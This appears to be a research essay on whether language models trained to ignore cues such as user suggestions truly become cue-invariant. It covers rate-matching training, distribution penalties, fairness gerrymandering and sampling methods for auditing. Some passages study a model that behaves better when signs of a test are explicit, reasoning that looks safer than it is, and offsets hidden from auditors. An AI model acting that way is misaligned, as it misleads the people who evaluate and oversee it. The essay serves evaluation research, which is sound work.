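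Even then, the protection is incomplete, because if the model mostly mentions the cue when following it, a penalty on the cued answer also discourages the mention. This may be why gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less after RMCT. When Imran and colleagues trained on two cue types instead of one, RMCT again reduced mentions much less than BCT did. They also cite evidence that rewards based only on outcomes can still make a model's reasoning look safer than it is. A developer could add a reward for mentioning the cue. For a similar purpose, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to say when a cue has influenced them, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

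### What rate matching costs

RMCT needed far fewer questions than BCT but more computing. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions for RMCT and 4,096 training examples for BCT, half of them ordinary instructions. In earlier trials, BCT had needed at least 2,000 examples to have a significant effect. But RMCT samples 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in all, so it takes roughly four times as much computing. It therefore suits a developer who has few prompt pairs but enough computing to sample many responses.

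The comparison is also limited by the difficulty of the test questions. No model got more than about 18% of them right on clean prompts, and a model that is guessing often changes its answer by chance. If it picks at random from five options, it switches to the cued answer on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of questions even when the cue has no effect. But chance produces just as many switches away from the cued answer, and those were much rarer than switches towards it, so chance cannot account for most of the switching.

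Imran and colleagues also counted even indirect references as mentions of the cue. A person or program monitoring the model without knowing what the cue was would notice fewer of these mentions. The results cover only two fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions. RMCT has not been tested against jailbreaks, for example.

### Matching distributions over many inputs

The methods described so far need two or more versions of each prompt. Ordinary data often contain only one version of each text, and only some of the texts have the unwanted feature. A developer can compare the model's outputs on texts with the feature to its outputs on texts without it. This training is fully distribution-level because no text is paired with another version of itself.

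Veitch and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss + λ · MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)).

Here f(X) is the model's output for text X, Z records whether the feature is present, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the square of the largest difference between their averages for any function in a large family. With the usual choices of family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. A penalty of zero therefore means equal rates, or aggregate parity, for a yes-or-no output, and identical distributions of scores for a numerical output.

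Equal distributions are sometimes the wrong target. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from film reviews and should ignore the genre. If comedies in the data received higher ratings, an accurate model that ignored genre would still predict higher ratings for comedies on average, and an unconditional penalty on differences between genres would count against it. In such cases, Veitch and colleagues use a conditional penalty, which compares reviews of different genres only if they have the same true rating. They show that this penalty is appropriate when the label affects the text, as a reviewer's rating does. If the text affects the label instead, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, the unconditional penalty is appropriate, provided that the selection of the data did not itself link the label to the feature the model should ignore.

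Their experiments support the distinction. In one, they changed the spelling of "the" and "a" in product reviews so that the spelling correlated with the rating. They trained classifiers with each penalty and tested them on the same reviews with the spelling reversed. The conditional penalty, which fits this case, cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of it badly reduced accuracy. In another test, on unaltered reviews, the unconditional penalty made a classifier more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

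Even the right penalty does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because changing the cue can raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others, leaving the distribution of scores the same. When a developer can construct pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, as with most cues in prompts, comparing the two outputs directly avoids this problem.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. A reward model can learn to favour long or flattering responses because the people who supplied the training judgments did. Pairs are hard to make here, since it is difficult to cut a 100-word response to 50 words without changing anything else. The paper instead sorts responses into bins, for example by length, and penalises differences in the distribution of scores between bins.

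To test this on sycophancy, they built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response in 80% of cases and the rejected one in the other 20%. They trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and a conditional one, applied separately to preferred and rejected responses, reduced it to 19.78%. It makes sense that the conditional penalty did better, because responses with the phrase really were better on average in these data, and the unconditional penalty works against a reward model that scores such responses higher.

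The measure may overstate the improvement, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the phrase were equally likely for every prompt, a result of 19.78% would mean that about 97% of responses still contained it, since 0.97⁵⁰ is about 0.2. The user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the test measures use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false claims.

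The conditional penalty was not always better. When Wang and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty reduced reliance on misleading topics the most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned those topics fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional penalty raised that accuracy to 88%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaces MMD with adversarial training. The method splits the reward model's internal representation into one part for predicting preferences and another for everything else, and removes from the second part whatever would help predict the reward.

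### Making the cue uninformative

A model may follow a cue because doing so was rewarded in earlier training. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Epistemic Independence Training, which is meant to remove that incentive through the training data. The method uses questions with two options and adds a claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim is right half the time, so a model that always follows it does no better than chance. Like the distribution penalties, this method depends on the whole dataset, since on any single question the cue is either right or wrong.

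Unlike RMCT, the method needs to know the correct answers. The reward has three parts: 0.1 for a response in the right format, 1 for a correct answer, and an extra term that depends on the cue. Leaving out the format term, the totals are:

| | Cue is wrong | Cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The extra term in this reward favors answering against the cue, so ignoring the cue is not the best strategy, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is. It would be if the reward counted only correct answers. On questions where the model has no idea of the answer, always following the cue gives an average reward of 0.25, guessing gives 0.425, and always opposing the cue gives 0.6. Choosing the cued option is the better strategy only if the model is at least 61% sure that the option is right.

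Much of the improvement seems to come from this tilt. The untrained Qwen3-4B kept its answer on 63.6% of questions when a cue for the wrong option was added, and the full method raised this to 80.0%. Without the extra term, the figure was only 65.8%, so balanced data alone did little. The balance was still needed to keep the model from learning to reject the cue. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong cues, the model kept its answer on 84.2% of questions with a wrong cue, but the figure for right cues fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

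Accuracy and stability can give different impressions of the same model. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on test questions from subjects that were not in the training data, with a cue for the wrong option:

| | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, untrained | 77.0% | 70.1% | 63.6% |
| Majority claim, trained | 84.4% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
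| Expert claim, untrained | 77.0% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| Expert claim, trained | 84.4% | 75.6% | 72.9% |

After training, the majority claim lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, which is close to aggregate parity, but it still changed 20% of answers. If every response chose one of the two options, about 10.5% of answers changed towards the cue and 9.5% away from it. Some of these changes may be chance variation between samples, which cannot be separated from the effect of the cue using these figures.

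For claims about expert opinion, which were not in the training data, the two measures even moved in opposite directions. The share of changed answers fell from 31.5% to 27.1%, but the loss of accuracy grew from 3.9 to 8.8 points, and a larger share of the changes went towards the cue. Wang and colleagues count the higher share of unchanged answers as transfer to a new cue, but the cue became more harmful as measured by the aggregate gap. Training also did not make the model less sensitive to the order of the options.

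The method seems to preserve mentions of the cue. In 50 sampled responses, the trained model acknowledged a conflicting cue and gave reasons for overriding it 78% of the time, compared with 8% for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on written examples of correct reasoning. That model said it was answering independently in 89% of responses but checked its answer by calculation or logical steps in only 12%, compared with 91% for the model trained with rewards.

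In a final test, expert claims that were always right raised the untrained model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model checks claims instead of rejecting them all. But they define epistemic independence as giving the same distribution of answers whatever the cue, and a model that gains 12.7 points from a cue does not meet that definition.

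## What can a model still do when only its rates are equal?

A cue can still strongly influence a model even when the behaviour rates with and without it are equal. Under aggregate parity, the model can follow the cue too often on some prompts and too rarely on others, as long as the differences cancel out. Per-prompt rate parity rules this out, but the cue can still change a response's tone, the reasons it gives, or the effort the model puts into it. Most of these problems have close counterparts in fairness research.

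### Trading one prompt against another

Kearns and colleagues use the term fairness gerrymandering for cases like their classifier that accepts only black men and white women, which passes separate checks by race and by sex. To get a language-model version, replace race with the cue and sex with the topic. The rates below are for giving the option that the user suggests in the cued prompt:

| | Without the cue | With the cue | Both together |
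|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Legal questions | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All questions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who compares prompts with and without the cue finds equal rates, and so does one who compares medical prompts with legal ones. The tester has to look at the cue and the topic together to see that the cue changes every answer.

Adding a third feature can hide the problem again. Suppose half the questions in each field are long, and the model gives the suggested option when an odd number of these statements are true: the cue is present, the question is medical, the question is long. Every rate broken down by only one or two of these features is then 50%, but the cue still changes every answer.

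Real models show milder forms of this. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT scored randomised résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. On average, black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than white applicants. But black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men, while black women scored about 0.156 points higher than white women. These effects largely cancelled, so a check on race alone would have shown only about a quarter of the gap among men.

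The direction of an effect can also depend on the job. In one set of results in *FAIRE* (2025), male résumés scored slightly lower in human resources (−0.06) and higher in business development (+0.16). These differences are small, and averaging over both fields would make them look even smaller.

An average gap near zero is therefore hard to interpret. Of the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten answered yes for female candidates significantly more often, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and one favoured men. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had gaps of about a tenth of a point or less. Sex may have had no effect on their decisions, or it may have had opposite effects on different résumés that cancelled out in the average.

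### Offsetting in safety training

Training can produce this kind of cancellation without anyone intending it. The best evidence comes from work on harmful responses, not cues. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, examined a common way to make a model helpful and safe at once. A cost model gives each response y to a prompt x a score C(x, y), where zero or less counts as safe. Training then makes the model as helpful as possible subject to

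E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where E is the average over prompts and responses. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5. The model meets the constraint, although the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation": overly restrictive responses to some prompts make up for unsafe responses to others.

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the constraint with

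E[max(C(x, y), 0)] = 0.

A very safe response now counts as zero, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the model fails. During training, RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe ones and adds a penalty for cost on the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises, up to a cap, as long as unsafe responses remain.

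Peng and colleagues compared RePO with SafeRLHF, which uses the average constraint:

| | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Alpaca-7B, SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

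With SafeRLHF, Llama met the average constraint easily, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The Alpaca results are the better test of the remedy because the two methods had similar average costs. RePO still left fewer than half as many unsafe responses, 3.9% compared with 9.4% for SafeRLHF. On Llama, RePO also lowered the average cost much further, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. The loss of helpfulness under SafeRLHF is consistent with some of its responses being too cautious.

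These figures come from the same cost model that guided the training. GPT-4, judging mostly different prompts, rated 72% of RePO's responses safe for Alpaca and 69% for Llama, compared with 51% and 46% for SafeRLHF. RePO was still well ahead, but by this measure it was far from making every response safe.

An average constraint stops reducing unsafe responses once the model meets it. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer.

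Limiting average harm differs from requiring equal rates with and without a cue, and RePO constrains every response, which is stricter than matching rates on each prompt. But opposite differences can cancel out in either kind of average, and training for aggregate parity could plausibly lead to this.

Suppose a cue raises the rate of the suggested answer from 30% to 50% in both medicine and law, with equally many questions in each. Training penalises only the squared difference between the overall rates with and without the cue. Lowering the rate on any question by one point then reduces the penalty by the same amount, even if the rate on that question is already too low. Suppose also that each point of reduction adds two units to the rest of the training loss in medicine and one in law, perhaps because the medical habit is harder to change without damaging other abilities. Lowering both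 fields by 20 points adds 40 + 20 = 60 units, while leaving medicine alone and lowering law by 40 points adds only 40. The second solution brings the overall rate back to 30%, but the cue still raises the rate by 20 points in medicine and lowers it by 20 in law. A penalty on each prompt's own gap would rule this solution out.

A company that knew which groups an auditor would compare could also create such offsets on purpose, by making the errors cancel within each group. Kearns and colleagues write of "intentional or inadvertent" gerrymandering, and they found that standard training methods produced similar violations on real data about crime in US communities. Deliberate offsets can be harder to find. An optimiser puts offsets wherever they increase the training loss least, so a tester who tries subsets that weren't used in training has a fair chance of finding them, but a person who knows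 the tester's subsets can hide the offsets inside them.

### The right number of the wrong cases

Statistical parity fixes how many members of each group receive a decision, but not which ones. Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but the members are badly chosen, and each has a similar case for a model trained to ignore a cue.

In the first, *reduced utility*, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, and the other group does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among finance students can recruit equally from both groups and still get the wrong people from the first group. The same can happen with a cue. Suppose a model flags student essays that may contain copied passages, and the cue is a note saying the writer is not a native speaker. The developer wants the model to flag essays equally often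 with and without the note. Awkward wording in an essay without the note may suggest that the writer has stitched together other people's sentences. When the note is present, awkward wording is normal and a sudden fluent passage is more suspicious. A model that flags the most awkward 10% of essays in each group has equal rates, but among essays with the note it flags honest ones and misses copied passages.

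A stricter constraint would not help here. Dwork and colleagues point out that the errors in their example come from ignoring group membership. The errors in the essay example likewise come from ignoring the note, so response invariance would require the model to keep making them. The note is irrelevant to how many essays deserve a flag but relevant to which ones do, and the mistake was to treat it as irrelevant to both.

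Their second example is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a group and their poor results then seem to justify discriminating against it. A firm can create the same bad record without malice, by picking members at random instead of looking for qualified ones. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest.

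The same can happen with users' suggestions. Suppose users suggest answers to 100 questions and are right on 30. On the clean prompts, which omit the suggestions, the model gives the user's answer on exactly those 30. With the suggestions added, it gives the user's answer on a random 30 questions, and on average only 9 of those answers are right. The behaviour rate is 30% either way. A developer who reads the logs sees that 70% of the suggestions the model accepted were wrong and may train it to trust users less. But the clean responses show that the model could have accepted all 30 correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

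*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for résumés with and without names. It found that one model scored an underqualified résumé higher when it had a Black-coded name, but not when it had a Hispanic or white one. In an average over all résumés, this would count as a gain for Black applicants, even though the higher score went to someone who was likely to do badly in the job.

The third example is *subset targeting*. An advertiser can show an advertisement equally often to people with and without HIV but still target those with AIDS, by showing it more often to them and less often to people who have HIV but not AIDS.

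The same pattern can occur when the cue is a sign that the prompt is a test. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests when there are no such signs. When there are signs, it never complies with the fifth of requests where they are explicit, but complies with 12.5% of the rest, where they are subtle. Its overall rate with signs is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%, so aggregate parity holds even though the model behaves best when the test is most obvious. Separating the prompts by topic would not reveal this, because the offset is between explicit and subtle signs. The difference between 10% and 12.5% could also be mistaken for chance in a modest sample.

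Equal rates can even come from a model that largely ignores the question. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that answers D to every prompt appears to resist every cue that names another letter.

### The same answer with different treatment

Requiring equal rates on each prompt would reveal whether a model accepts suggestions at random or depends on explicit signs of a test, because both change the rates on individual prompts. It would still miss any influence on behaviour that nobody measures.

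Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the corresponding problem in fairness. Two loan applicants are identical except for their demographic group, and a model approves both. But it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias. The condition they propose is that

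P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b),

where E(X) is the explanation of the decision, X_rel the features relevant to the task, and A the protected attribute. In words, people who are alike in every relevant way should have the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group.

A model that gives two applicants the same decision for different reasons during a test can still decide differently when their circumstances change. Suppose it approves a loan for any applicant with a score above zero. The first applicant gets +6 for income and −2 for debt, and the second gets +4 and −3, so both are approved. If both debts double, and the penalties with them, the scores become +2 and −2, and only the first applicant is approved.

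Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and the model answers "no" in 90% of samples whether or not the patient says they would like to stop. Per-prompt rate parity holds for that answer, but the rest of the response can still differ. The model might explain the risks plainly when the patient gives no opinion, but apologise, call stopping an understandable choice and mention the risks only at the end when the patient wants to stop. The patient may well come away with a different impression. The cue could also reduce effort, for example by making the model check its reasoning less carefully when the user has already suggested an answer. The final answers might then be just as good on easy questions and worse only on harder ones.

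Rate matching leaves a model free to mention the cue, but it also lets the cue affect tone and effort. Rewarding only the outcome can also change the reasoning indirectly. Imran and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The model may generalise from what training rewards in its answers to what it writes in its reasoning, or safe-looking reasoning may make safe-looking answers more likely and so earn reward along with them. The same general pattern appears in work on social bias, where *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing a targeted bias can worsen biases that the developer did not target.

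Even if a developer measures more behaviours and matches the rate of each, changes within a single prompt can still cancel out. Suppose a model gives answer B in half its samples and sounds confident in half, with and without the cue. Without the cue, it is confident in half of its B answers and half of its other answers. With the cue, it is confident in all of its B answers and none of the others. Both rates are still 50%, but the user's suggestion now determines which answer sounds convincing. This is the same problem as in the gerrymandering example, with answer and tone in place of race and sex. To detect it, the developer has to compare the rate of confident B answers, which rises from 25% to 50% with the cue.

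### When an aggregate target is good enough

Aggregate targets remain attractive because measuring them takes relatively few responses. If a behaviour occurs in about 30% of responses, a tester can estimate the difference in rates with a standard error of about 2 percentage points from one response to each of 1,000 prompts with the cue and 1,000 without it. Measuring the difference on a single prompt that precisely takes about 1,000 responses to each version of the prompt. Doing so for 1,000 prompt pairs takes 2 million responses instead of 2,000.

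An aggregate target also doesn't need prompt pairs. Kearns and colleagues say a main attraction of statistical criteria is that one can check them without assumptions about the population. A developer can compare ordinary conversations in which users state an opinion with those in which they don't, even if no one could write a version of each conversation with the opinion cleanly removed. The comparison is less informative than one with pairs, because users who state opinions may also ask different questions.

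Dwork and colleagues prove that under statistical parity, an outcome alone gives no information about which of two groups a person belongs to. Equal rates likewise guarantee that, in an even mix of prompts with and without the cue, an observer who sees only whether the behaviour occurred learns nothing about whether the cue was present. This holds however the cue is expressed, even if it is spread across the whole text.

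An aggregate measure misses more when the cue has opposite effects more often. In Imran and colleagues' experiments, few answers switched away from the cued option, so the aggregate gap would have captured most of the cue's influence. It would have captured only a small part of the changes that remained in Qwen3-8B's answers after Han and colleagues' on-policy training. An aggregate gap may therefore be better for discovering that a model follows a cue than for judging whether training has fixed it.

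Finally, aggregate parity allows variation that a developer may want. In the essay example, the best model would flag awkward essays from writers without the note and suspiciously fluent ones from writers with it, at the same overall rate. Per-prompt rate parity forbids this, because the model would have to flag each essay equally often with and without the note. But aggregate parity also allows a model to flag the wrong essays, so a developer who relies on it has to check separately within each group that the flagged essays contain copied passages.

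## How can one check whether a constraint holds?

A tester can only estimate a model's behaviour rates from samples, which vary by chance. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer to a question 30% of the time, with or without the cue. If the tester samples one response with the cue and one without, exactly one of the two will give the suggested answer in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. These differences are due to chance, but a tester who looked only at the raw switch rate could conclude that the cue changes almost half the answers. Similarly, a tester who compares enough subgroups will find large gaps in some by chance.

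### Separating the cue from chance

If a model's true rate of giving the cued answer is p without the cue and p′ with it, independent draws switch towards that answer with probability (1 − p)p′ and away from it with probability p(1 − p′). Subtracting the second probability from the first cancels the chance switches and leaves p′ − p. This is only the aggregate gap, which can hide opposite effects.

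A tester can measure the noise by running the clean prompt twice. The average rate isn't enough to calculate it, because a model that gives the suggested answer on the same 30% of questions every time shows no disagreement between runs.

Subtracting this clean-against-clean control from the raw switch rate can still mislead. Suppose the cue raises the rate from 70% to 90%. Two clean responses disagree 42% of the time, but a clean and a cued response disagree only 34% of the time, because the cue has made the model more decided. The subtraction gives −8 points for a cue with a 20-point effect. A second control, which runs the cued prompt twice, fixes this. Let D be the disagreement between clean and cued responses, W between two clean ones and W′ between two cued ones. Then

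2D − W − W′ = Σₖ (pₖ − pₖ′)²,

where pₖ and pₖ′ are the rates of answer k. In the example this is 0.68 − 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.08, or 0.2² for the suggested answer plus 0.2² for any other answer. It is zero only if the two prompts have the same distribution of answers. Two responses to each prompt are enough to estimate it, though the estimate is useful only as an average over many prompts.

Conversations need a different control, because the model's earlier answer stays in the context. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied what happens when a user objects to an answer and asks again. Their control deletes the objection and keeps everything else, including the first answer. Even without the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers, depending on the condition. Two independent samples would be the wrong comparison, because they miss the effect of the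 earlier answer on the next one. When Huang and Zhang planted a model's less usual answer as a bare verdict, the models dropped it only about half as often as independent samples would have.

### Giving both prompts the same luck

Another way to remove chance switches is to use the same random numbers for both prompts. The program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model gives the suggested answer if u is below its rate for that prompt. With the same u for both prompts, the answers differ only if u falls between p and p′, which happens with probability |p′ − p|, so a model with equal rates never switches.

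*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for two models that answer the same prompt with one of two tokens. The mathematics is the same for one model and two prompts. In the paper's experiments on multiple-choice questions, sharing randomness cut the number of samples needed by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes and by up to 75% for more similar models, but made essentially no difference for very dissimilar ones. The method should therefore help most when the cue has little effect, which is also when chance switches are most misleading.

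With more than two answers, the result depends on how the program uses the random numbers. Suppose a cue that suggests C changes the rates of A, B and C from 40%, 30% and 30% to 20%, 30% and 50%. The switch rate is then:

| How the two answers are drawn | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| Independently | 68% |
| With the same u | 40% |
| With the same random number for each option | 25% |
| With as much agreement as possible | 20% |

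Suppose the same random number u, between 0 and 1, selects the answer to both prompts. The clean prompt gives A when u is below 0.4, B from 0.4 to 0.7 and C above 0.7. The cued prompt gives A when u is below 0.2, B from 0.2 to 0.5 and C above 0.5. At u = 0.3 the answer changes from A to B, even though B is equally likely under both prompts.

The third method adds a separate random number to each option's log probability and picks the option with the largest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each option is picked with exactly its original probability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this method to generate altered versions of student writing. It records the random numbers, changes the prompt and then reuses the same numbers.

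The last method reaches the lower limit, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − pₖ′|.

Here the limit is 20%, because 20 points of probability must move from A to C no matter how the draws are paired. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) calls a pairing that reaches this limit a maximal coupling. In the example, the program draws an answer to the clean prompt and keeps it if it is B or C. If it is A, the program keeps it half the time and otherwise changes it to C.

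The choice of coupling matters more for a whole vocabulary of tokens than for three options. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated pairs of distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18. Samples from each pair agreed 82% of the time under a maximal coupling in every case, but between 0.4% and 63% of the time when they shared u, depending on vocabulary size and the shape of the distributions. The simulation did not use outputs from a language model.

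If the model reasons before it answers, even a maximal coupling at each token can exaggerate the cue's effect on the answer. Once one word differs, the model continues from different text, and the two responses can diverge for reasons that have little to do with the cue. A tester who cares only about final answers can instead sample each prompt many times and compute the total variation distance from the answer counts. With few samples this estimate is too high on average, so the tester also needs a clean-against-clean control.

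Fixing the random seed also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to servers processing requests in batches. Batch size changes with the load, which slightly changes the arithmetic. Mahale recounts that when a model always chose the most probable token, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions, which first diverged at the 103rd token. With code that made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all the completions were identical. Mahale recommends replaying an unchanged prompt first and reporting no effect smaller than the variation this reveals.

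### How many samples each check needs

While 1,000 responses per condition give the aggregate gap with a standard error of about 0.02, checking prompts one by one takes far more. To detect a gap of 0.05 on a single prompt at two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.025. At rates near 50% this takes N responses per condition, where

√(2 × 0.25 / N) = 0.025, so N = 800.

At 800 responses per condition, testing 1,000 prompt pairs takes 1.6 million responses. Even then, a true gap of exactly two standard errors reaches the threshold only about half the time. Detecting the same gap 80% of the time takes nearly 1,600 responses per condition.

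Testing whether the cue affects any prompts takes far fewer responses than identifying which ones it affects. With 10 responses per condition at rates near 30%, each prompt's estimated gap has a standard error of about 20 points, which is too large to judge that prompt. But the tester can square the estimated gaps, subtract the part expected from sampling noise, and average over all 1,000 pairs. This takes 20,000 responses and can detect a typical (root-mean-square) gap of about 6 points, even if the gaps cancel out in the overall rates. The subtraction is necessary because sampling noise alone would make the estimated gaps average 16 points in size, even if the cue had no effect.

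These calculations treat the prompts as fixed. If the tester wants to generalise to other prompts, the choice of prompts adds further noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models that carries over to two versions of a prompt:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (ω² + σ²/K + σ′²/K) / δ².

Here n is the number of prompt pairs, K is the number of responses to each prompt, and δ is the average gap to detect. The variance of the true gaps between prompts is ω², and the average variances of single responses to the clean and cued prompts are σ² and σ′². For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.84. Suppose δ is 0.05, ω is 0.2, and σ² and σ′² are both 0.21. With one response per prompt, the tester needs about 1,440 pairs and 2,900 responses. With ten responses per prompt, the tester needs only about 260 pairs but over 5,000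 responses. Repeated sampling is therefore a good choice only when prompt pairs are scarce.

Combining repeated samples with pairing can let a test detect much smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a tester ignores that both models answered the same problems, the smallest difference they can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated samples as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

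### Searching for the worst subgroup

An aggregate check can miss effects that cancel between subgroups, as in the gerrymandering example, so a tester also has to look within subgroups. Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size. For statistical parity, their condition is

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every group g in the collection,

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A group with 1% of the population and a 50-point difference counts as much as one with half the population and a 1-point difference. They include the weight because no one can estimate the rate of a very small group reliably. For prompt pairs, β(g) can be the gap between the rates with and without the cue inside the subgroup.

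With 20 yes-or-no features, such as "medical", "long" and "in French", there are about a million ways to choose which features a subgroup must have. The main difficulty is the computation needed to find the worst subgroup. The amount of data is less of an obstacle, because the number of examples needed to estimate the rates for all these subgroups grows only in proportion to the number of features.

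Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfair group is equivalent to searching for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, and women, who make up half of them, are accepted 70% of the time. The rule "accepted if and only if a woman" then predicts the classifier's decisions with 70% accuracy. In the other direction, any rule that predicts these decisions better than chance picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate. This learning problem is known as *weak agnostic learning*. It requires finding a rule that beats chance whenever some rule in the class clearly does, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no features.

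That result concerns the worst case. The equivalence holds on each dataset separately, so if an ordinary method such as logistic regression predicts the decisions well on one dataset, it also finds an unfair group there. For prompts, a tester could train a simple model to predict from a prompt's features whether the cue will cause a switch towards the cued answer (+1), away from it (−1) or neither (0). The prompts with positive predictions form a candidate subgroup. If the search finds nothing, the method may still have missed a subgroup.

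The same search can guide training. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of prediction errors and fairness penalties.
2. The Auditor finds the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, it adds a penalty for that group.
3. The Learner chooses again, taking into account the average of all the Auditor's past choices, and the Auditor likewise responds to the average of the Learner's past classifiers.

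The final classifier picks one of the Learner's past choices at random for each decision. This averaging keeps the Learner from moving the unfairness from one group to the next. This version is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and only if both players solve their search problems exactly. A slower version reaches an approximate solution in a polynomial number of steps under the same assumption.

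Kearns and colleagues tried the simpler version on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 122 features for each of 1,994 US communities. The classifier had to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Auditor searched for groups with unusual false positive rates, where the classifier wrongly flagged low-crime communities more or less often than it did elsewhere. A group could be all the communities for which any chosen weighted sum of 18 features, mostly related to race, exceeded a cut-off.

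Most runs had converged by 6,000 rounds, though a few still hadn't by 8,000. The most accurate classifiers had an error rate of about 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025. A gap of that size would arise, for example, if a group's low-crime communities made up a quarter of the dataset and had a false positive rate 10 percentage points from the average. Removing every gap the Auditor could find raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for a classifier that flags no communities. The Auditor relied on linear regression, so it may have missed some unfairly treated groups, and all these results come from the training data, so the balance may not hold for other communities.

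Predicted probabilities can instead be checked for calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the statements to which it assigns a probability of 70%, about 70% are true. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently of Kearns and colleagues, requires calibration within every group in a large collection. A model that is calibrated overall could still fail by being overconfident on medical questions where the user has suggested an answer. Multicalibration compares predictions with the truth, whereas rate parity compares a model's behaviour under two conditions, so neither guarantees the other.

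### Which subgroups of prompts to check

The model's own uncertainty is one of the most useful ways to divide prompts. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge moral dilemmas and drew 21 answers to each before applying any pressure. When the user then stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model's answers had been clearly divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. The effect on Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 25.5 points, but it was 91.7 points on the model's ten most divided questions. Settled questions were so numerous that they still contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions moved most.

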